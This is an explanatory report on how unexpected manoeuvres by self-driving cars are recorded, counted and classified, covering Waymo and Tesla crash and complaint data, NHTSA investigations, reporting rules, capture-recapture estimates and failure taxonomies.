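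In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched crashes of self-driving cars with similar crashes of human-driven cars. Self-driving cars did better in most situations, but the odds of a crash involving one were 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times higher during turns. These results suggest where to look for weaknesses, but they don't establish the risk per turn, because the researchers had records of crashes but not of all the turns that ended safely. A taxi that spends its day on city streets makes far more turns than a commuter on a freeway, so it could have more crashes while turning even if each turn were no riskier.

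### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates. A 2025 comparison by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the company, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January that year.

One study took Waymo's crashes from the Standing General Order data and built human benchmarks from crash records and mileage for the same areas. It matched the types of vehicle and road because a national average that included rural highways would have been a poor comparison for a city taxi. It compared crashes by outcome, such as a reported injury or an air bag deployment, and by crash type.

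The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's rate was 96% lower than the human rate for such crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% lower for those with an air bag deployment (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

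The researchers work for Waymo, but outsiders can check the crashes against the federal data. Counting crashes with injuries or air bag deployments also leaves less room for flattering definitions, and these crashes are harder to overlook than scrapes. The human benchmark is less certain. Drivers do not report every injury crash to the police, so researchers must estimate how many are missing, and they cannot exactly match where and when a taxi fleet drives. Such errors might change a reduction by several percentage points, but they could hardly account for one of 96%.

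Waymo has since driven much further. Its rate for the period to June 2026 is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If that rate is based on about 270 million miles, it represents roughly 180 crashes, and the uncertainty interval from chance alone would be about 0.58 to 0.78. The overall rate is therefore fairly precise, but far too few crashes are fatal to support equally firm conclusions about deaths.

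### A good average can include strange driving

A low crash rate and a persistent odd behaviour are entirely compatible. Suppose that a fleet with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles has a quirk: once in a million miles, a car drives into a closed lane. One in 50 of these mistakes ends in an injury crash. The quirk's contribution is:

1 per million miles × 1/50 = 0.02 injury crashes per million miles

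Removing the quirk would lower the rate from 0.67 to 0.65 injury crashes per million miles. If human drivers had 3.5 (an invented figure), the fleet's advantage over them would rise from 80.9% to 81.4%. Over 270 million miles, the quirk would cause five or six of about 180 crashes, but chance could easily move the total by more than 20 in either direction, so nobody could detect the quirk from the crash rate. But at 6 million miles a week, the cars would enter closed lanes about six times a week, often enough for road workers to complain and for a regulator to act.

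Waymo's critics and defenders can therefore both be right about the facts. Road workers' reports of having to jump clear of a robotaxi can be accurate even though the fleet has fewer crashes, but they do not show that it is more dangerous than human drivers overall. The crash rate limits how much injury all of the fleet's behaviour, odd or ordinary, has caused so far in the crashes it counts, but it does not measure how often the cars do something odd without crashing.

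The limit also applies only to the driving in the study. Kusano and colleagues' 56.7 million miles were on surface streets, so their results cannot show how Waymo's cars handle a coned-off freeway lane. An average over several years also combines many versions of the software. If an update introduced a fault last month, the earlier miles would dilute its effect, and the fleet's record could look excellent for some time afterwards.

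## Where are odd manoeuvres recorded when nobody crashes?

If a robotaxi drives into a closed lane and out again without hitting anything, the event doesn't appear in crash data. Whether anyone writes it down or films it depends on who was there and whether they had a reason to.

| Record | Who writes the entry | What prompts it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner complaints to NHTSA | Owners and drivers | A fright, often followed by news coverage of the same fault | Few entries about robotaxis, which have no private owner |
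| Defect investigations | NHTSA's engineers | A cluster of complaints, crashes or press reports | Faults that nobody reported stay out |
| Recall filings | The company | Its decision that a safety defect exists | No entry for behaviour the company considers harmless |
| City and fire-department logs | Firefighters, bus drivers and other city staff | A car that gets in the way of their work | Mostly blocked streets and emergency scenes |
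| Filings to the California Public Utilities Commission | The company | A reporting deadline | Only the categories that the commission has defined |
| Passenger and bystander video | Whoever has a camera | Something strange enough to film | Favours events that look dramatic |
| Research collections | Researchers and volunteer editors | A news story or an official report | Repeats the biases of its sources |

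### Phantom braking

Phantom braking in Tesla's cars came to light through complaints. Crash reports would not have revealed it, because investigators never found a crash.

Any owner can send NHTSA a complaint online or by phone. In November 2021 the agency began to notice complaints from drivers of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. The drivers said their cars had braked for no visible reason while using adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver assistance (Level 2) systems. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency had 99 such complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation. Its opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), gives 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. The agency later put the number of cars at 695,000.

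Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, which is enough to alarm the driver behind but well below the threshold of 5 metres per second squared for California's new braking reports. A typical case would therefore go unreported even if those reports covered Level 2 cars.

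The likely causes involve how the cars measured distance. In mid-2021 Tesla switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with that change. Many drivers also reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road. A shadow returns no radar echo, so a car with radar can check a camera's false detection against a second measurement, while a car without radar has only the images. This explanation fits the complaints, but NHTSA did not formally identify a cause. Radar can also produce false alarms, for example from overhead signs.

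Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed the braking. Reports then fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, more than four years after opening it, without requiring Tesla to do anything. It had counted 1,182 complaints in its own records and 25,731 reports held by Tesla, or 25,900 in all after removing duplicates. The summary lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If that count covers all the reports, they came from about 0.5% of the cars, which averaged about seven reports each.

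Complaint counts depend partly on publicity. NHTSA noticed that complaints rose around a related recall, press coverage and the opening of its own investigation. Suppose that 1,000 drivers experience phantom braking every month. If 1% of them complain in an ordinary month and 5% do so after a television report, complaints rise from 10 to 50 although the cars have not changed. The updates probably contributed to the later decline in complaints, but owners may also have grown used to the braking or lost interest in reporting it.

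The absence of crashes is stronger evidence. If the 25,900 reports were a fair sample of phantom braking, finding no crash among them would put the risk below about one in 8,600 per event, with 95% confidence. Drivers who were hit from behind would presumably have been more likely to file a report than those who were only frightened, which would put the limit lower still.

However, that low risk applies to cars with human drivers, who typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. A driverless car that brakes for a shadow has nobody aboard to do that. NHTSA also wrote that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a defect.

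### Red lights and wrong lanes

Complaints also make up most of the evidence in a newer investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which NHTSA opened on 7 October 2025. Despite its name, the version of FSD in customers' cars is a Level 2 system. The investigation's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.88 million cars and 58 incidents.

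| Source | Incidents | Of which crashes | People injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner complaints | 44 | 3 | 5 |
| Crash reports under the Standing General Order, and press reports | 14 | 11 | 18 |

Neither the complaints nor the second row shows how often FSD's traffic violations end in a crash. The complaints alone suggest that they rarely do, while the second row suggests that they usually do. The 11 entries in that row from the Standing General Order are crashes by definition. The other three are articles by journalists in *MotorTrend*, *Business Insider* and *Forbes* about driving the cars. A reviewer on a test drive is watching for mistakes and has a reason to publish them.

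The incidents fall mainly into three types. Some involve more than one type, so the rows overlap.

| Behaviour | Complaints | Press reports | Crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to obey or correctly recognise a red light | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entering an opposing lane, or trying to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

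At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the fault might be repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there.

A human is responsible for supervising the car, so the agency is also examining whether drivers get enough warning to intervene. A driver waiting at a red light may have her foot off the brake because the car is stationary. If the car then sets off, she has to notice, check that the light is still red and brake before reaching the cross traffic.

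The number of complaints had risen to 62 by 3 December 2025, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter asking Tesla for its records. The agency requested a timeline of each alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and including the car's perception of signals and its planned path. It also requested the miles driven with FSD engaged, which could be used to calculate the number of incidents per mile.

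Tesla had trouble finding the incidents in its own files because its search for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation returned mostly unrelated records. On 12 January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). It expected to analyse only ten relevant incidents a week in detail. Even a company with extensive vehicle data may therefore depend on whether customers name the violation when they describe an incident.

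On 20 March NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 17 April to finish the crash timelines. The case was then still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed or upgraded it since. A separate investigation covers how FSD performs in poor visibility. NHTSA upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and expanded it to about 3.2 million cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). An engineering analysis typically comes before a recall.

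In the visibility case, by contrast, NHTSA listed nine incidents, all of them crashes, and no owner complaints. This may be because glare impairing a car's cameras is harder for a driver to notice than the car running a red light, at least until the car fails to brake.

Recall filings are even more selective, because the company writes them after deciding that it has a safety defect. Waymo's recall over flooded roads recorded a dangerous response before anyone was hurt. Its cars' honking was a nuisance, which Waymo could address with ordinary software updates instead of a recall.

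### Video as evidence

Videos sometimes reach regulators through the press. In September 2025 six drivers told NBC News that Tesla's FSD had made mistakes at railway crossings, and four supplied videos. NBC found seven more online, and NHTSA said it had raised the problem with Tesla, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). The following month NHTSA mentioned railway crossings in the document that opened its traffic-violation case, and in December it included them in its definition of the alleged defect. The federal crash data would not have contained a near miss at a crossing, but the sequence of events doesn't prove that the videos caused the change.

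The problem persisted in August 2026, when the motoring journalist Lei Xing posted dashcam footage of his Tesla approaching a railway crossing at 9 mph. The warning lights were flashing and a train was sounding its horn. The car slowed, then tried to cross, and Lei braked. Lambert reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) that the car was running the newest software version and that the website Electrek had documented at least two similar cases that year.

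Footage like this is good evidence that a behaviour exists. Lei's video also showed that the self-driving mode was on, which a bystander's video of a private car can rarely show. But such footage is poor evidence of how often the behaviour happens, because few people post videos of a Tesla waiting properly for a train. A video from a journalist with a large following is also more likely to reach the news than the same recording from another driver.

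Members of the public can also send videos to NHTSA by filing a defect petition, which the agency must grant or deny. On 23 September 2026 it received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. The evidence consisted of three links to videos and included no crashes, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency opened a review covering about 1,000 cars on 9 October, but this does not mean it has accepted the allegation.

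Robotaxi passengers film from a better position, but the cars often drive empty. Fixed cameras avoid some of these problems because nobody has to decide to start filming. Cameras on Austin's school buses, for example, recorded Waymos passing the buses while their stop arms were out.

### Firefighters and the utilities commission

City staff record incidents in which robotaxis make their work harder. In 2023, San Francisco firefighters wrote reports when driverless cars blocked their engines, drove into emergency scenes or approached their hoses. The fire chief had counted 55 reports by August. The city's transport officials had a broader list of nearly 600 incidents since 2022, drawn from sources such as emergency calls and public complaints, and believed it was incomplete.

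Firefighters are credible witnesses when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, and they write their reports independently of the company. But they have no reason to record an illegal turn that doesn't affect them, and a crew on a busy night may not have time to write anything. The city was also opposing a rapid expansion of robotaxi service at the time, which gave officials a motive to collect bad examples. Individual entries are therefore worth checking against the cars' recordings, but the city could not demand those because the state regulates self-driving cars.

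The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the cars as a passenger service, while the DMV regulates them as vehicles. Companies regularly file data with the commission on rides, miles and stoppages. The two-minute threshold for a stoppage also captures cars that later drove off on remote advice, which the DMV's immobilization reports leave out. Because companies file these entries on a schedule, the record doesn't depend on a witness complaining, but it misses events that don't fit its categories, such as a car waiting 110 seconds at a green light or driving past a stopped school bus.

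### Research collections

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. A robotaxi that narrowly misses a cyclist can qualify, but usually only if someone has published a story about it. The database is therefore useful for finding examples but unsuitable for calculating how often such incidents happen.

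In *AVOID*, Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023) merged official American crash reports with news reports from around the world. They downloaded 3,844 federal records and 560 Californian crash reports, then removed entries that appeared in both. They added the weather, land use and road type at each location. They also found 52 crashes in the news, using language models to translate foreign stories and extract the details.

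In 43.8% of the crashes taken from news stories, somebody died or suffered an incapacitating injury. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the press's preference for severe accidents. The news stories also supplied drivers' accounts and sometimes video, which researchers can use to reconstruct the car's path. But AVOID is a collection of crashes, so it adds little about manoeuvres that didn't end in a crash.

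### Duties to report events that did no harm

All of these sources rely on a witness, a crash or a narrow official category. Regulators could instead require companies to report safety-relevant events whether or not anyone was hurt, as airlines do. NHTSA has declined to require such reports for near misses, but European rules require more, at least as written.

| Rules | Duty concerning events without harm | Status in early December 2026 |
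|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | Manufacturers monitor incidents and report critical ones, including potential safety gaps | In force since 2021 |
| The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems | Manufacturers monitor cars in service and report safety-relevant occurrences | Not yet in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | Manufacturers report listed occurrences, some within a month and others yearly | In force since 2022 |
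| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Ministers can require companies to share safety information; regulations supply the details | Law passed, but the main authorisation scheme is not yet running |

The EU regulation imposes the broadest reporting duty now in force, covering faults and other circumstances that may have affected safety without causing an accident. These can include an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision, a failure to reach a minimal risk condition, or driving outside the operational design domain. If a self-driving car swerved and another driver avoided it, the swerve would be absent from the American crash data but could appear in a European report.

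The UN's broader regulation would extend similar duties to many more countries. A UN working party approved the text in January 2026 for a vote that June. Under the governing treaty, a new regulation takes effect no sooner than six months after the UN notifies the member countries, so in practice this one could not apply before 2027.

Britain's government aims to have its full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already defines a traffic infraction by an automated vehicle as something that would be an offence if a human driver did it. No collision is necessary, so the company could face sanctions if its vehicle illegally passes a stopped one. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame.

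These duties suit unexpected manoeuvres better than a crash threshold does, but they cover only the events that a company notices. European reports also go to the authorities and are not added to a public file like NHTSA's spreadsheets, so outsiders cannot easily check what companies include.

### Estimating what two logs both missed

Where two logs cover the same kind of event, their overlap gives an estimate of how many events neither one caught. Ecologists use the method to count fish. Suppose that a fire department logs 20 blocked streets in a month, the robotaxi company logs 15, and 12 events appear in both. The department caught 12 of the company's 15 events, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all events, its 20 entries imply this total:

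20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Between them, the logs contain 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different events, so about two of the estimated 25 are missing from both. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. An overlap of ten instead of 12 would have given a total of 30.

The method assumes that the logs are independent, meaning that an event in one log is no more or less likely than any other event to be in the other. That often fails, because a dramatic event attracts everyone's attention. Suppose that 100 events occur, of which 20 are dramatic and 80 are quiet, and each log catches 90% of the dramatic ones and 5% of the quiet ones. Each log then has 18 + 4 = 22 entries. On average about 16.4 events appear in both, nearly all of them dramatic, and the estimate is:

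22 × 22 / 16.4 = about 30

The true total is 100. The two logs match so closely that they look nearly complete, but they lack most of the quiet events.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if a dispatcher sends each report to either the police or the transport agency, because the two logs will then hardly overlap. Failing to match entries has the same effect. If the fire department writes "near the park" while the company gives coordinates, a researcher might recognise only nine of the 12 shared events, which would raise the estimate from 25 to 33. NHTSA asked Tesla to list the matching complaint and crash-report numbers beside its own records, which should prevent many matching errors in the FSD case.

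The phantom braking figures can be used to estimate how many cases went unreported. NHTSA's 1,182 complaints and Tesla's 25,731 reports add up to 26,913, but the total without duplicates is 25,900. If the only duplicates removed were reports that both had received, the overlap is 1,013, which gives an estimate of about 30,000 cases, with roughly 4,100 reported to neither.

But the two logs were probably not independent. In the FSD case, NHTSA gave Tesla copies of the complaints it had received. If it did the same here, and half of the overlap was such copies, removing them would raise the estimate to about 59,000. That figure would still leave out drivers who felt the car brake, pressed the accelerator and would never have reported it.

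## How are unexpected manoeuvres sorted into kinds?

Counting unexpected manoeuvres, or matching them between two logs, requires deciding which ones are of the same kind. An engineer looking for the part of the software to repair will sort them differently from a crash investigator trying to establish which vehicle hit the other. Several schemes are therefore in use, and an event that is easy to label in one may not fit any category in another.

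### By failing component

The simplest scheme sorts manoeuvres by whether the fault lies in perception, prediction, planning, control or the hardware. The company can then use the label to decide which team should investigate. This works well when investigators have the car's logs. Without them, they have to guess the label from how the car moved.

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted publicly reported incidents, mostly badly placed stops, into perception, planning and control failures. They classified a car that blocked emergency vehicles on their way to a mass shooting as a failure of control and planning, and another that blocked an ambulance near a fatal shooting in Austin as a failure of perception and planning. Their short descriptions of the two events don't explain why the classifications differ.

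Even a company's own account can leave unclear which module was at fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that its cars might drive into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error. Federal component codes are too broad to distinguish them. NHTSA filed the flooded-road recall under "autonomous/self driving", and its *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) has the same code with "software" added.

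Some schemes classify hardware faults in more detail. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides sensor faults into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, with a fifth class for combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture in. In end-to-end designs, by contrast, most failures would fall within the single trained model and get the same label.

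### By what is odd about the scene

Camera software researchers often classify scenes instead of failures. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) uses five levels, ordered by expected difficulty of detection.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Some or all of the image | A leaf on the windscreen, or glare at the end of a tunnel |
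| Domain | The general setting | A car from continental Europe drives in Britain, where traffic keeps left |
| Object | A thing the software has not met | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Familiar things in an odd place or number | A fallen tree on the road, or a demonstration |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The scheme helps developers decide what footage to collect and which kind of detector to try. Heidecker and colleagues extended it to radar and lidar. Their version, described in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), groups the levels into sensor, content and temporal layers. They also added a "method layer" for cases in which the trained model reaches its limits. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) cites this proposal among earlier work.

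A scene's level depends on what the software has learned. Breitenstein and colleagues count an open railway crossing as a novel scenario if the software was not trained on one, so the crossing stops being a corner case after retraining on such scenes. The scheme also has no category for odd behaviour by the self-driving car in an ordinary scene, such as the empty Cruise car that stopped in the middle of an intersection.

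Some scenes are hard because the crucial fact isn't in the image. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) gives the example of slowing down beside parked cars because a child might run out. The depth of floodwater is similarly hidden, since a camera records only the surface.

### By cause

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, describes them as a causal chain. A triggering condition in the scene exposes a functional insufficiency (a weakness in the design). This produces an output insufficiency (a wrong result inside the system, such as a missed object), which leads to hazardous behaviour.

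Functional insufficiencies come in two forms. In an insufficiency of performance, a sensor or algorithm does its job too poorly. In an insufficiency of specification, the system does what its designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) classifies any fallback that cannot safely handle foreseeable situations as an insufficiency of specification.

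Outsiders can rarely observe the weakness that causes a wrong output, so Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) classified the wrong outputs instead in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*. They watched 32 videos of road tests, just over ten hours in total, and compared the street with what the car's display showed. They found 71 situations with a wrong output and judged that 62 could have led to a collision or another hazard if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had acted differently.

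One classification has 16 types, each judged against the physical facts, the traffic rules or human intuition. For example, a "ghost object" contradicts the physical facts. The type closest to an unexpected manoeuvre is the "counter-intuitive motion plan". It is one of the hardest types to apply consistently because drivers' intuitions differ.

Fu and colleagues also classified more than 2,500 Californian disengagements from 2021 and attributed five times as many to insufficiencies as to faults. This supports the case for a standard separate from ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, but the boundary between insufficiencies and faults is not sharp. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a sensor that drifts out of calibration with age may count as either.

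### By control loop

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the idea that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, look for unsafe commands, and work out how each could come about.

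A command can be unsafe in four ways, which earlier cases illustrate:

- Nobody gives a command that safety requires. The Uber car at Tempe did not brake in time.
- Somebody or something gives a command that causes a hazard. The Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. During the San Francisco power cut, staff could not confirm quickly enough that cars could cross.
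- The command ends too soon or lasts too long. A car stops for a school bus but moves off while the stop arm is still out.

The diagram can include people. A remote agent wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus's signals were not active. This mistake began outside the car, so a list of the car's modules has no entry for it. In STPA the agent is a controller, and analysts would examine what the agent could see and why the car acted on the advice. They can also model what an operator knows and intends, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains for a medical robot. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends the method to end-to-end driving systems, where a list of modules is least informative.

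STPA is better for understanding events than for counting them. One event may involve several unsafe commands, and two teams that draw the diagram differently may list different ones.

### By outcome

Crash investigators sort events by what hit what, how each vehicle was moving beforehand and how badly anyone was hurt. American police grade injuries on the KABCO scale, from K for a death to O for no apparent injury. Investigators can assign these labels without knowing anything about the software, so the labels can be used to compare companies with each other and with human drivers.

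Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in federal reports on driverless cars with the mix in human drivers' police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. The comparison doesn't require mileage data, but without such data it cannot show whether driverless cars or human drivers crash more often.

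Jang also found that the driverless car was stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles facing the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. The driverless cars may have been waiting sensibly or stopping needlessly, and the crash type doesn't show which.

Towing can be a misleading sign of a crash's severity. A tow truck removed only the self-driving car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159. Jang attributes the difference largely to operators, who tow cars that cannot resume automated driving, even if the damage is light.

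### By type of bad driving

FluidTest, the review method Sun and colleagues used to compare planned paths with a good driver's path, lists 32 "threats". They drew the list from California's handbook for human drivers. Most entries are traffic offences, such as running a red light, straddling lanes or ignoring a flagger at road works. Six describe poor driving that may break no law, including blocking traffic unnecessarily, drifting sideways for no reason, and hesitating after starting to merge.

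Those six matter a good deal for odd manoeuvres. Driving-quality problems appeared in 33% of the test scenes for the planner Poutine, and collision threats in 17%. A scheme based on crashes would leave out many of the driving-quality problems.

Each threat has a decision graph, a series of checks that ends in one of five results: the threat is confirmed, the evidence is too weak, the car had a lawful reason, another threat fits better, or the threat does not apply. For an unsafe lane change, the graph first checks whether the car completed a lane change, then whether it had enough room. It also allows for reasons such as an obstacle. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive.

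### The flooded lane under each scheme

In April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed and kept driving. Waymo named the entire driving system as the component involved and gave no cause, so some of the labels below are conditional.

| Scheme | Label | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Probably planning; perception if the car misjudged the depth | Which team should investigate | The water, the road and the doubt about the cause |
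| Corner-case level | Scene, as water in an unusual place; domain, if the oddity is the weather | What footage to collect | The response: a car that stopped would get the same label |
| ISO 21448 | Trigger: deep water on a fast road. Insufficiency: specification if the rule was to slow down, performance if the depth estimate was wrong | The link between scene and weakness | How often it happens |
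| STPA | The car did not command a stop; the operator had not kept it off the road | Decisions made outside the car | A single label that people can count |
| Outcome | No crash type unless the car struck something; no occupant to injure | The harm done | The detection, the slowing and the danger |
| FluidTest | Nearest fit: unsafe speed for conditions | How the driving fell short of a good driver's | Why it happened, and that the right speed was zero |

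The STPA label most closely matches Waymo's first remedy, which was to restrict where and when the cars could run. A lasting repair depends on whether the car followed a bad rule or misjudged the water's depth, which is the choice in the ISO 21448 row. Better depth sensing will not fix a bad rule, and a stricter rule may make a car that misjudges depth stop for puddles.

### Do different coders choose the same label?

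Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare kinds of event. In a set of fatal crashes in Arkansas, 97.9% had nothing to do with road works. A program that always answers "no road works" agrees with the official record 97.9% of the time, but chance agreement is also 97.9%, so its kappa is zero.

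Three of Sun's researchers reached a kappa of 0.71 on 151 scenes, which is good agreement. But they only judged whether a planned path added any threat, which is much easier than choosing among 32 options. Two of the three were less consistent until they received guidance with more examples. Two people outside the project, who did not get that guidance, agreed less well.

Crash narratives are harder to classify. In *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025) asked four experts to judge from 50 Iowa police narratives whether each crash was related to an intersection. The experts matched the official labels on this yes-or-no question only 49% to 67% of the time. The paper gives conflicting kappas for agreement among the experts, from 0.20 to 0.58, so the comparison with the official labels is more useful. That comparison doesn't show who was wrong, since the official labels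 contain errors too.

Language models can code thousands of narratives cheaply, but their scores vary widely by question. Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, tested six models on 4,194 fatal crashes. The models' average kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, and a crude keyword search scored 0.26. The models declined to answer more than half the time, but matched the record in 88% to 95% of the cases they did answer. The narratives averaged 35 words and probably often left out the lighting or the road surface. If so, a better model would not help much.

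Jang's model did better on federal reports about self-driving cars. It matched the structured fields on crash type 74% of the time and on injury severity 98% of the time. It scored 87% on which vehicle struck the other, but it recognised only seven of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle. The operators write the narratives in these reports, and Jang concludes that the model followed their framing despite instructions to rely on the points of contact.

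Clustering sorts manoeuvres without a fixed list of kinds. Software groups similar descriptions or videos, and then a person or a language model names the groups. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) did this with 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses, all from human-driven cars. The groups included rear-end collisions, unsafe cut-ins and rarer kinds such as failures in poor visibility. These groups make sense, but finding the same ones in new data would be stronger evidence for them.

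### Why companies' own terms cannot be pooled

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that California's old disengagement reports had no set categories for causes, so researchers invented their own. Companies also invented their own categories. According to Consumer Watchdog, the state had to ask eight companies to clarify their reports for 2017. Waymo then explained that a "perception discrepancy" meant that part of the perception system had failed to detect an object correctly.

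Companies may describe the same kind of event by the component involved, the movement ("unwanted maneuver") or the scene ("construction zone"). Suppose three companies each have ten cases of a car drifting into a coned-off lane, and each company uses a different one of these descriptions. A researcher who uses the reports to count events at road works will find ten when there were 30. Rereading the reports won't recover the other 20 if they contain only the stock phrase.

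Researchers also cannot always translate one term into another. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a disengagement blamed on route planning could come from the planning software or from bad sensor data, and that California's data did not show which.

### Events that fit no category

Most of these schemes would have no category for the honking Waymos, because no module failed, the parking lot was an ordinary scene, nothing crashed, and none of FluidTest's threats involves a horn. STPA could cover the episode only if the analysts had listed disturbed sleep as a loss to prevent.

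Manoeuvres that fit no named category belong in a class called "other", because growth in that class can reveal a new behaviour. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 unexpected manoeuvres a year, with about 97 in each of ten named categories and 30 in "other". The next year, a new behaviour adds 60 more. If coders put them in "other", that class triples, and somebody will probably investigate. If coders must pick a named category and spread them evenly, each category grows from 97 to 103, which is well within the chance variation of about ten.

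Language models may also tend to force accidents into classes that don't fit. In *Enhancing Traffic Accident Classifications* (2025), the model Gemma matched human labels for 44% of accidents. It put 69% of the accidents that people had labelled "other" into the class for accidents involving stationary vehicles.

An "other" class is useful only if it excludes events that nobody can identify. Jang's list uses one class for both crashes of an unlisted type and narratives too vague to classify, so growth in that class could mean either a new kind of crash or worse reporting.

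### What a shared scheme would need

A shared scheme would need separate fields for the car's movement, the scene, the suspected cause, the people involved and the outcome. California's new reports have set categories for causes, but these mix parts of the car, such as software, with features of the scene, such as construction. A company could record a car's misreading of traffic cones under either, so counts will be comparable only if companies all mark both or follow the same rule for choosing one.

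Coders should be able to enter more than one cause and record how they know each one. For the flooded lane, they could enter the movement and the scene with confidence, but would enter the cause as "unknown" until Waymo disclosed it. Outsiders could identify the movement from a video, but only the company could supply most causes.

The definitions would need worked examples of borderline cases, since examples improved the labelling in Sun's study. Two people should code a sample of events independently and publish their kappa for each field, because they can agree well on average but hardly at all on one field. The original descriptions should stay on file, and the categories should have dates and version numbers. Then, when coders find a new kind of manoeuvre among the events labelled "other", they can check older events to see when it began.

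## Why can the rare cases not be listed in advance?

A classification scheme sorts manoeuvres that somebody has already seen. Developers would rather list troublesome scenes before any car encounters them, so that they could test each one and fix what fails. Some entries are obvious, such as school buses, road works and floods, and Tech Brew (2026) points out that many of the robotaxi failures in the news involved situations too common to count as edge cases. The rest of the list is hard to write because nobody knows how long it is.

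### Too many combinations

Suppose that a developer describes each scene by 20 attributes, such as the weather, the type of road and the position of the nearest pedestrian, and allows five values for each. The number of possible scenes is:

5^20 = about 9.5 × 10^13

A simulator that ran 1,000 scenes a second would need about 3,000 years to run every combination. Many combinations are impossible or dull, but if even one in 1,000 were worth testing, testing a single version of the software would still take about three years.

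Software testers often settle for covering pairs, which means choosing scenes so that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of each other attribute. Twenty attributes with five values each form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 4,750 combinations to cover. One scene covers 190 of them, so 25 scenes would be enough if none repeated a combination. With 20 attributes some repetition is unavoidable, so the minimum is higher. A set of 210 scenes picked at random would miss fewer than one combination on average.

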